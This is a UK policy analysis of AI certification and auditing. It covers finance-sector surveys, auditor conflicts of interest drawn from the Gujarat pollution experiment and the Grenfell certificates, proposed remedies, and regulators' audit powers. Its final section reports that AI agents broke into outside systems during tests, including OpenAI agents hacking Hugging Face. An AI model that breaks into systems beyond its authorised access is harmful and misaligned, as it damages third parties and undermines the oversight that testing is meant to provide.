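Finance provides some of the best UK evidence on how companies check the AI they buy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series that the Bank now runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

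A supplier's assurance could be anything from a sales presentation to an accredited certificate. The 81% figure therefore shows how much firms depend on their suppliers, but not how good the suppliers' evidence is.

Bought-in systems made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators warned that the respondents and the scope had changed between surveys, so the increase is less certain than the current level. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a sample of 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey. The results describe those firms rather than the whole financial sector.

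Many firms want to know more about the AI they buy. Limited transparency was a major constraint on using bought-in AI for 34% of respondents, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to suppliers' models. After talking to about 140 firms in 2025, the FCA similarly called it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits a firm's own risk framework, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

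An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would solve only part of this problem, because a bank would still need test results to judge whether a supplier's credit model suits its own borrowers.

The auditor would also have to check more than documents before issuing a certificate. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring. If AI suppliers are similar, an auditor who only asked to see a policy would pass nearly all of them.

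Some financial firms would like a common standard for AI suppliers. At AI roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026), participants complained that negotiations with suppliers were slow because some suppliers knew little about the rules that financial firms must follow. Several suggested that the Bank bring the two industries together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. Others expected the market to produce such standards eventually, though with some drawbacks in the meantime. If banks accepted the same certificate, a supplier would not have to answer the same questions for each one.

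A certificate can't replace a duty to report changes. A bank that relies on a three-year certificate should also have a contract requiring the supplier to give notice before replacing the model.

### Insurers and investors

An insurer could use a certificate to decide whether to cover a company's AI, what to charge and what to exclude. In late 2025, major insurers were trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, attributes this to legal uncertainty about the most general AI models. A certificate would not settle who is liable when a model causes harm, so if Parker is right, it might not persuade an insurer to drop the exclusion.

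Cybersecurity offers a more encouraging precedent. UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get insurance with their Cyber Essentials certificate if it covers the whole organisation. The UK government says that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims, but those that choose to get certified may have been more careful to begin with, so certification may not explain the whole difference.

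Whether an audit improved companies or merely identified the careful ones matters less to an insurer than to a government. If certified companies make fewer claims, the insurer can charge them less either way. Insurers also see the claims, so they should be among the first to find out whether AI certificates predict fewer of them.

Investors have less evidence to rely on. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) compared listed manufacturers that had certified their quality management with similar companies that had not. The certified companies' financial performance improved after they decided to seek their first certificate, but the size and timing of the improvement depended on the choice of comparison companies. An investor considering Pennine could reasonably treat its certificate as a modest sign of good management.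 It might be more useful to find out how many hospital trusts refuse to buy without one, because that would directly affect Pennine's sales.

### Regulators

A regulator with too few inspectors could use certificates to decide whom to visit first. The Food Standards Agency does this with farms, so members of approved assurance schemes get fewer official inspections. The approach is sensible as long as inspectors still visit some certified farms and compare the results with those from uncertified ones. If they found just as many problems on the certified farms, the certificate would be useless as a guide to risk.

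Financial regulators have not let firms pass responsibility to a supplier or its auditor. Wraight notes that regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence, risk management and contingency planning. A bank can include a supplier's certificate in its evidence, but if the supplier's model treats borrowers unfairly, the bank still has to explain why it thought the certificate was enough.

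### The public

Most people don't choose which AI system a hospital or bank uses on them, so a certificate rarely affects what they buy. But it might affect whether they accept a decision, complain about it or support wider use of AI.

Many people in the UK distrust AI and AI companies. KPMG (2025), working with the University of Melbourne, found that 42% of people in the UK were willing to trust AI. In a government survey of about 30,700 adults, DSIT (2026) found that 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, although tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

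People look to AI companies as well as independent regulators to keep AI safe. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 58% said an independent regulator should be most responsible for safe use, and 58% said the companies that develop AI should be (respondents could evidently choose more than one answer). People over 55 preferred regulators to companies, while those aged 18 to 44 preferred companies.

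Support for outside control is nevertheless very strong. In the same survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful product. Parker reports a later poll of 1,928 adults in which 89% thought independent regulation was important and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Such questions tend to attract agreement because they don't mention drawbacks. But in the same poll, 89% agreed that AI products should not be released until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.

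These poll results are weak evidence that people would trust a private certificate, so they offer little support for the current certification market. A regulator can stop a company from selling a product, while BSI can only withdraw its certificate. The public support was also for mandatory tests of AI products, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary and covers how an organisation manages AI.

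Nesta, a British innovation charity, has piloted a way to include the public in the verdict. An independent AI expert first reviews a public-sector tool against a standard list of risks, using sources such as evaluations of earlier trials. Members of the public then learn about the tool through videos and dilemmas, and judge whether its risks are acceptable. The process produces an advisory label on how ready society is for the tool. It makes sense to ask the public, because an engineer has no special authority on whether a council should use AI to write notes about a vulnerable child. But people can only judge the risks they are told about, and the expert's review relies on existing information, so it could miss a fault that only a new test would reveal.

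### Do certificates change sales or conduct?

Companies certified to older management standards have often had better results than uncertified ones, but companies that seek a certificate differ from those that don't. They may be larger or more ambitious, or they may have just hired a better manager. A simple comparison would attribute the effects of all these differences to the certificate.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to deal with this by matching Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. Their sample had nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for differences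 the researchers couldn't measure, such as how ambitious a company's managers are.

In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, Terlaak and King (2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. Improvements in the factories' operations did not explain the growth, which was greater where buyers found it harder to get information about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate helped mainly by reassuring customers. AI buyers also know very little about suppliers, so Pennine's certificate could increase its sales even if Pennine Rank didn't change.

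Some evidence also links certification to better conduct. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American sites that were major sources of air pollution. Sites certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than other sites did, even after the study allowed for past emissions, past compliance and the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to join. This is probably the most encouraging result for AI, because ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on bias.

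But the comparison is limited by the available data. Factories can measure their chimney emissions, and the American government had been collecting the figures for years, but nobody collects comparable figures on how many qualified applicants lose interviews because of recruitment software. Until someone does, researchers will find it easier to show that AI certificates increase sales than that they reduce harm.

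A better study of AI certification would begin before companies get certificates. If more companies wanted subsidised audits than a scheme could pay for, the government could choose among them by lottery, then compare complaints, incidents and test results two years later between the companies that were chosen and those that weren't. The lottery would spread ambitious managers roughly equally between the two groups, which matching can't guarantee.

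### When readers trust a certificate too much

In the government's focus groups, people treated certificates and kitemarks as shortcuts. This saves time, but people can easily take a certificate of one thing as a guarantee of another.

Suppose that 80% of companies with sound AI management sell fair software, compared with 50% of companies with weak management. If the trust is 60% confident that Pennine's management is sound, it should be 68% confident that the software is fair. A very informative certificate could raise its confidence in the management to 93%, but its confidence in the software should rise only to 78%. A manager who saw the certificate and felt 93% sure that the software was fair would be making a serious mistake, even if the auditor had done everything right.

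A verdict can help earn trust if its wording reflects how much work was done. After a limited review, a financial auditor reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong, while after a full audit she gives a positive opinion. Few people outside the profession would notice the difference, so the wording works best for readers who already know the convention.

Since 2013, auditors of the UK's main listed companies have also had to describe the biggest risks they considered and how they dealt with them. An AI assessor could do the same in plain language. The laboratory that tests Pennine Rank could put the limits of its test on the first page of its report, where a hospital manager is much more likely to read them than in an appendix.

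Food hygiene ratings are a good model for stating a verdict briefly. The Food Standards Agency publishes a score from 0 to 5 for restaurants and shops, and explains that it reflects hygiene on the day of the inspection, not the quality of the food. The public register includes poor scores. Businesses in Wales must also display their scores, so a customer there who sees no sticker has good reason to be suspicious.

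The public databases of management-system certificates are less informative. A buyer can use CertCheck or CertSearch to check whether a certificate is genuine, but neither records failed applications. The buyer also has to read the certificate's scope, because a search for Pennine would show a valid certificate even if the buyer were considering its interview-scoring software, which the certificate doesn't cover.

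## Who pays the auditor, and how certification can fail

Pennine chose its certification body and pays it. The hospital trust and its job applicants depend on the result but have no say in who carries out the audit. An auditor who reports a fault disappoints her customer, and if she misses one, the people relying on her may never find out.

Repeat business adds to the pressure. Suppose the certification body expects to earn £10,000 a year from Pennine for the next five years, and reporting a major nonconformity makes Pennine 20 percentage points more likely to leave. Reporting it then costs the body £10,000 on average. If a scandal over a careless certificate would cost it £200,000 in lost clients, the body gains financially by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. Many auditors would report the nonconformity anyway, against their employer's financial interest.

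A company can also shop for a lenient auditor without a dishonest deal. Pennine can get quotes from several bodies and ask other companies which one was easiest to satisfy. If enough clients do this, strict bodies lose work to lenient ones. A body that also sold advice would have another reason to keep Pennine happy, and might end up auditing procedures its own colleagues had written.

### What the accreditation rules leave open

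ISO/IEC 17021-1 is strict about advice but leaves the other two pressures largely in place.

| Pressure | What the standard forbids or requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advice | The body may not sell advice on management systems, and a former adviser normally stays out of a client's certification for two years | General training courses, and other services that do not count as advice |
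| Repeat business | The body must record financial threats to its impartiality and deal with them, and the auditor may not make the final decision | Payment by the client, for as many years as the client likes |
| Shopping for a lenient firm | The body may not suggest that using a particular consultant makes certification easier | The client's free choice of certification body, and its freedom to leave after a strict audit |

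These rules do not apply to a laboratory that tests chatbots or a consultancy that evaluates frontier models. Accenture, for example, helps companies adopt AI and also works with Anthropic on evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or agree to one.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on paying auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

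About half the factories, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

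The factories with the new arrangement then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The biggest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much any one change, such as random assignment, would have achieved alone.

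AI certification bodies face similar incentives, but the remedy would be harder to copy. Gujarat's factories had a legal duty to be audited, whereas a careless AI company that disliked its assigned auditor could go without a certificate. An engineer can also check an auditor's reading by measuring the chimney's emissions again, but no measurement could settle a disagreement between two auditors about whether Pennine's impact assessment was good enough.

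The comparison is closer for tests that produce a number. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was a warning sign. If a testing firm's clients kept scoring just above their pass marks, such as 91% against Pennine's 90% criterion, a reviewer could notice the pattern from the firm's reports without repeating any tests. The pattern would help the reviewer decide which tests to repeat, but it would not prove dishonesty, because developers may stop improving a product once it passes.

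### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. It spread so quickly mainly because the cladding was made of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, explains how these panels and other flammable products got reassuring certificates.

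The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, issued the panels' certificate in 2008. Builders could rivet the panels flat or, as at Grenfell Tower, have them folded into "cassettes" that hung from rails. A French laboratory had tested both forms in 2004, but the manufacturer, Arconic, gave the BBA fire results only for the riveted form. The BBA did not ask for the cassette results, and its certificate did not explain that the form could affect how the panels burned.

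The BBA also discussed the certificate's wording with Arconic and accepted Arconic's changes. When the BBA later reviewed the certificate, Arconic ignored its requests for information and faced no penalty.

The BBA was even less careful with K15, an insulation product from Kingspan. It certified a fire rating for K15 that no test data supported, and for years it accepted Kingspan's own text on fire performance. In the first two versions of the certificate, the BBA told designers to consult Kingspan about using K15 on buildings over 18 metres high. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), another certifier, also adopted manufacturers' wording, and it ignored warnings that its K15 certificates were wrong. LABC (2024) accepted that some criticism was justified and said its own investigation had reached the same conclusions.

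The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a privatised government agency, ran large-scale fire tests. After a wall system containing Celotex's insulation failed a test in February 2014, the manager of BRE's test hall, who had received no training in independence, advised Celotex on how to improve the system. It passed a second test with extra fire-resistant boards that BRE's report did not mention.

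The Grenfell Tower Inquiry accepted that manufacturers had deceived the BBA and LABC, but thought rigorous procedures would have prevented this. It traced the BBA's failures to the conflict between attracting customers and examining their claims strictly. Because that conflict was part of the BBA's business, the Inquiry thought other certificates were probably affected too.

### How UKAS missed the problems

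UKAS had accredited both the BBA and BRE. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's 13 product categories at least every four years, but according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry it reviewed wall and cladding products only once between 2008 and 2016. It also planned to watch one of BRE's large-scale fire tests every year from 2011 to 2016, but there is a record of only one such visit, in 2016.

UKAS's reviews were also too shallow. Its assessors checked whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. But Arconic's contract described one step only as "behaviour under fire", so the assessors could not tell what the BBA's staff should have done, let alone whether they had done it well.

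After the fire, UKAS sent a team to re-examine the panels' certificate. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, including on cladding. UKAS allowed this because its rules required a gap of only two years. On the first visit, the team failed to notice that the fire results covered only riveted panels. It required two corrections, both of which the BBA had already planned.

In 2021, a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, so UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, and later withdrew the milder report too. The same assessor made many adverse findings at BRE's next routine assessment, but by then the focus had shifted from BRE's past to its current performance.

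The Inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust". UKAS relied on certifiers to report their own failures, rarely visited without notice, and could punish them only by suspending or withdrawing accreditation.

UKAS has a similar conflict of interest, because the bodies it accredits pay its fees. As a monopoly, it is under less pressure than a certification body, but it still loses income if it withdraws a large customer's accreditation. The Inquiry did not attribute UKAS's leniency to this conflict.

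### How UKAS and the government responded

UKAS told the Inquiry that its systems had needed improvement. It changed its contracts so that confidentiality no longer prevents it from warning about fraud or danger to people's health. UKAS welcomed the final report and said it had already learned important lessons from the fire. It also reviewed all the criticisms through a reform programme called PACE.

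The Inquiry wanted the construction regulator to take over certifying building products. In its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the UK government accepted all of the Inquiry's findings but rejected that solution, arguing that it would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator. This concern is reasonable, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous product might be slow to admit its mistake. But private certification also has a conflict of interest, and ministers still had to explain how they would control it.

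The UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper*, which went out for consultation in February 2026, proposes licensing every UK body that tests or certifies construction products. These bodies would also have a duty to act in the public interest. The regulator could restrict or ban poor performers, and could certify a product itself if it had a specific safety concern. It would also review UKAS's performance and set up an oversight board. UKAS would have to publish anonymised audit findings and make more unannounced visits.

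The UK government also said that UKAS needed to do more to show that its reforms had worked. The government has published its response to the consultation.

These plans cover only construction products, so a firm that certifies AI would not need a licence. The government still sees a role for accreditation, and plans to require fire risk assessors to prove their competence to a UKAS-accredited certification body.

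### Could the same things happen with AI?

The BBA and BRE worked under the accreditation standards for product certification and laboratories, not the one for certifying AI management systems. But several of their failures could easily recur in AI certification.

An AI certificate or test report could cover the wrong version of a product. A laboratory might test Pennine Rank with one language model while customers used it with another, much as the BBA examined evidence on riveted panels while the builders used cassettes. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to find out how customers use the software, without relying on Pennine's description.

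A developer could also hide its failures. In the government's consultation on construction products, some respondents complained about specially prepared "golden samples" and about manufacturers who repeated tests until they passed. AI tests are especially vulnerable to this because they are easy to repeat. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers disclose a product's full testing history. AI auditors could ask for the same history, but they would need access to the developer's logs to check that it was complete.

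UKAS could again focus too much on paperwork. It can easily confirm that a certification body has written down what its auditors must know about recruitment software, but it will struggle more to judge whether someone with that knowledge would notice that Pennine's test for age bias was badly designed. Few people have the expertise to judge that, and some assessors will probably have worked for the firms they assess, as the BBA's did.

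Investigators could work out which product had burned, but if recruitment software unfairly rejects a few older applicants at each of 100 employers, perhaps nobody will ever connect the cases. A weak AI certificate could therefore last much longer than the BBA's did.

### BSI's two roles

BSI helps write standards, and its group also sells copies of them, trains people to use them, and certifies, for a fee, that companies meet them. BSI therefore earns more if a standard is popular, and could be tempted to favour one that is easy to certify or to give its own auditors early notice of changes. Its official role may also attract customers who assume its certificates have government backing.

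BSI operates under some important safeguards. Committees of outside experts write the standards by consensus. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, so BSI could not have written it to suit itself, and LRQA and other competitors certify against the same text. UKAS and two foreign accreditation bodies check BSI's certification work. BSI has no shareholders to demand dividends, although it still needs customers.

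The UK government has criticised BSI's role in standards for construction products. It said that its own dealings with BSI had lacked structure, and that charging for standards was a barrier for small firms, even when the standards were mandatory. Neither criticism is evidence that BSI has distorted a standard to help its auditors. But a small AI company might reasonably object to having to buy a standard, just to find out what the standard requires, from the same group that sells the audit.

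BRE shows how a double role can go wrong. It developed the main large-scale fire test for cladding, published the pass criteria, advised the government and sold the tests. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that, in 2014, a senior BRE employee was more concerned about a threat to BRE's position as an adviser than about public safety. Unlike BSI, which has competitors, BRE was for many years the only organisation in the UK that could run the test.

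When it announced its UKAS accreditation, BSI warned that the rush to advertise AI audits could create a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. BSI had an obvious interest in giving this warning, since none of its competitors had that accreditation yet. The warning was still fair, but the BBA and BRE were both accredited when they failed, so buyers should not assume that an accredited auditor is careful.

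### Which remedies are worth the cost?

Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. They also call for urgent study of alternatives to having the audited company pay. The main options differ a lot in cost.

| Remedy | How it could work | Main cost | Main weakness |
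|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | UKAS or a regulator draws the auditor from an approved list | Running the draw, and time for the auditor to learn an unfamiliar business | A company can refuse to take part if the audit is voluntary |
| Pooled fees | Companies pay into a fund, which pays auditors a set rate | Administration, and higher fees if the rate covers thorough work | With a flat fee, an auditor earns the same for doing less |
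| Rotation | A company must change auditor after a fixed number of years | Each new auditor has to start from scratch | The company still chooses the replacement |
| Repeat checks | A second team repeats a sample of audits | Roughly the price of another audit each time | Two honest auditors may disagree |
| Liability | People harmed by a careless certificate can sue the auditor | Insurance, which clients end up paying for | It is hard to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm |
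| Public reports | The auditor publishes what it checked and found | Time spent removing confidential information | Companies may become less open with the auditor |
| A supervisor of auditors | A public body inspects audits and penalises bad ones | A levy or public money | The supervisor may become too trusting |

Random assignment and pooled fees work best together. If Pennine paid into a pool but chose its own auditor, lenient auditors would still attract more work. Both remedies probably depend on making audits compulsory, as Illinois will do for large frontier developers from 2028. A 2021 New York City law already requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

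Auditor rotation is more familiar. UK listed companies must normally invite bids for their financial audit at least every ten years and change auditor after 20. An auditor near the end of its term has less to lose by being strict, but it may still want a reputation for being easy to work with. Rotation would be less useful for AI certification at the moment because there are few accredited bodies to choose from.

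Liability would help most if both the company that paid for the audit and its customers could sue the auditor. English courts have been reluctant to let customers do this. In 1995, the House of Lords ruled that a ship inspection society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo that sank after the society's surveyor had let a damaged ship sail. The hospital trust could face a similar obstacle if it relied on Pennine's certificate, because it has no contract with the certification body.

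A supervisor could inspect finished audits and publish the results for each firm, as the Financial Reporting Council does for the auditors of large British companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. UKAS already does part of this job for certification bodies, but does not publish a comparison of how well they perform.

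Repeat checks look like the best value for the UK's current AI certificates. Suppose a certification body has issued 100 certificates and ten of them are unsound. A second team that repeated five randomly chosen audits would have a 42% chance of picking at least one unsound certificate. Repeating 20 would raise the chance to about 90% and add around 20% to the total cost of auditing.

UKAS could probably require this through its contracts with certification bodies, without a new law. The second team should start with facts it can check, such as whether Pennine carried out an impact assessment before each significant release. UKAS would need to choose both the team and the sample, because a certification body that chose its own checkers would have the same freedom Pennine has now.

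## What UK law and public buyers require

Random assignment and pooled fees would work best if companies could not refuse an audit, but UK law makes very few AI audits compulsory. As of December 2026, organisations that build or use AI have no general legal duty to have it audited. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI, the most powerful systems. Pennine could therefore sell Pennine Rank for years without any outsider checking it.

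Pennine and the hospital trust have legal duties that an audit might help them meet. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, an organisation must assess the risks before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, as ranking job applicants with AI generally would. But the organisation makes this assessment itself. Under the Equality Act 2010, the trust may not select staff in a way that puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage unless it can justify doing so. A rejected applicant can take the trust to an employment tribunal, but the Act does not set out how employers should check their software.

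Public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that a police force had broken this duty when it used live facial recognition. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found the secrecy understandable but said it did not enable the force to meet its own duty.

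This ruling is the closest thing in UK law to a general duty to check AI for bias, but it applies only to public bodies, which can do the check themselves or use an outsider. The trust could not rely only on Pennine's claim that the software is fair. Pennine's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably not be enough either, because the auditor did not test the software for bias.

### Regulators that can bring in outsiders

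In some sectors, a company needs an outside check before it can sell a product, or a regulator can order one later.

| Type of check | Who triggers it | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a medical device | A manufacturer that wants to sell a device above the lowest risk class | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the regulator if it asks |
| ICO audit by consent | The ICO or the organisation, if both agree | The ICO | The organisation and the ICO, which normally publishes a summary |
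| Compulsory ICO audit | The ICO | The ICO | The organisation and the ICO, which may publish a summary |
| Report by a person the ICO has approved | The ICO | The organisation | The ICO and the organisation |
| Data protection certification | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation and the certification body, which must give the ICO reasons for its decision |
| Skilled-person review in finance | The FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England | The financial firm | The regulator and the firm |
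| Skilled-person review in online safety | Ofcom, the communications regulator | The online service | Ofcom and the service |
| Cyber security inspection of an essential service | The regulator for that sector | The operator, if the regulator requires it | The regulator and the operator |

Customers and the public rarely see a full report from any of these checks. The checks differ mainly in how freely the company can choose its examiner.

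### Medical devices

Software that helps diagnose or treat a patient can count as a medical device. Manufacturers of devices in the lowest risk class can generally declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices need a certificate from an approved body, which examines their evidence and quality systems. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) designates and monitors the approved bodies, which include BSI.

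An approved body's assessment of a medical device is much closer to product certification than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. An approved body that examined a medical chatbot would want evidence that it was safe and performed as intended for a stated medical purpose. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the approved body, which creates the same conflict of interest that was behind the Grenfell certificates. The MHRA's supervision reduces the risk but does not remove it.

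A medical device's risk class determines whether an outside body examines it. The MHRA has acknowledged that some software is in too low a class and proposed moving it to a higher one. Pennine Rank is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it, because it assesses job applicants, not patients.

### The ICO's audits of recruitment software

In 2023 and 2024, the ICO audited companies that supplied AI for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not name them when it published its findings in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*.

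Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name. Some suppliers collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Some wrongly described themselves as processors of an employer's data, which would leave most of the legal responsibility with the employer.

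The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. It also found some good practice, including suppliers monitoring their tools for accuracy and bias.

To compare older applicants with younger ones, Pennine needs to know their ages. It would be better to ask applicants for their age group than to guess it from the dates on their CVs. The ICO criticised guesses of this kind because they can be wrong and candidates may not know about them. Pennine should explain why it is asking and keep the answers away from the people who choose whom to interview.

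The ICO's audits had two advantages over certification audits. The auditors did not depend on the companies for fees, and they checked the companies against the law instead of the companies' own targets. But the companies had agreed to take part, so they may have been more careful than the rest of the market. ICO audits also rely mainly on documents and interviews, so they can miss bias in the software itself, as certification audits can.

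The hospital trust could not tell from the published report whether Pennine was one of the companies. The trust could ask Pennine whether the ICO had audited it and, if so, make access to the full findings a condition of the contract.

If a company refuses an audit, the ICO can make one compulsory by issuing an assessment notice. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO require an organisation to commission and pay for a report from someone the ICO has approved. This could be useful for AI because the ICO could approve a specialist laboratory with skills its own auditors lack.

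Companies can also apply for data protection certification. The ICO approves the criteria for each scheme, and UKAS accredits the bodies that issue the certificates. A certificate covers a specific use of personal data, so it is more informative about a product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ICO can take data protection certification into account when deciding on a fine. However, the first schemes covered subjects such as age checks and the disposal of old computers, not AI recruitment.

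### Skilled persons in finance and online safety

If the FCA suspects that a bank's lending software treats some borrowers unfairly, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets it require the bank to commission a report from a "skilled person", usually an outside consultant, accountant or lawyer. The FCA sets the questions and must approve the bank's choice of reviewer. It can also appoint the reviewer itself and make the bank pay.

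The bank still pays, but the regulator has more control over the review than a certification body's customers do. A reviewer who wants more of this work needs to satisfy the FCA, which may ask her to review other firms. But if the bank is allowed to suggest a reviewer, it may suggest someone it expects to be lenient.

The bank's service suppliers must also give the skilled person reasonable help. The Bank of England's survey found that most firms relied on their AI suppliers' assurances, and a skilled person could ask a supplier for the evidence behind those assurances. This would be harder if the supplier was abroad or the evidence belonged to another company further along the supply chain.

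Ofcom has a similar power under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media and search services, including some AI chatbots. It could use this power to check whether a platform's moderation software was missing illegal material. Ofcom must obtain a skilled person's report before ordering a service to use a particular technology to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse.

Neither law requires the reviewer to have UKAS accreditation. The regulator decides whether the reviewer has the necessary skills, so it can choose an AI specialist from a field with no accreditation scheme. A regulator usually orders a review because it is already worried about a firm, so most AI systems in finance and on social media will never go through one.

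### What public buyers ask for

Public buyers can ask for checks that the law does not require. The Cabinet Office's procurement note PPN 017 includes questions that central government buyers can ask to find out whether a bidder used AI to write its bid and whether it will use AI to deliver the service. The note does not require bidders to have their AI audited.

Under another note, PPN 014, central government buyers must ask for Cyber Essentials certification or equivalent evidence of cyber security in certain contracts, including many that involve personal data or IT services. There does not appear to be a similar government-wide rule for ISO/IEC 42001.

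A buyer can still ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, within limits. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a condition for taking part must be a proportionate way to ensure that suppliers can perform the contract, and a buyer who asks for a particular qualification must accept equivalents. At least three UKAS-accredited bodies now certify AI management systems, but few small suppliers are likely to have a certificate yet. A buyer who insisted on one could get very few bidders, and could select some of them more for their paperwork than for the quality of their software.

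The trust could instead award marks for good evidence of any kind. In its 2024 guidance *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, DSIT advises employers to consider impact assessments, bias audits and performance tests when they buy recruitment software. The trust could ask each bidder for these, then write into the contract its right to test new versions and see outside audit results. This would take more work than asking for a certificate but would give the trust much better evidence that it had met its duty under the *Bridges* ruling.

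In 2024, the government also consulted on AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire for companies to assess how they manage AI, and suggested building it into procurement. Companies would fill it in themselves, so even this would not have given buyers an independent check.

Government departments are expected to publish records of some of the algorithms they use, which helps outsiders find out that a system exists. A supplier that wants government work may therefore have to disclose more about its product than it would to a private customer.

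### The measures of 12 October

Pressure for stronger rules grew in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the government had not ruled out a legal requirement to test frontier models before release. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in September after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

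Narayan was reluctant to propose a law on frontier AI, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this was overstated, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material could be sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. In any case, copyright law does not establish whether a model is safe, and most frontier models come from abroad.

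On 12 October, the government told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. It said AISI would continue testing new models and officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would also extend a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

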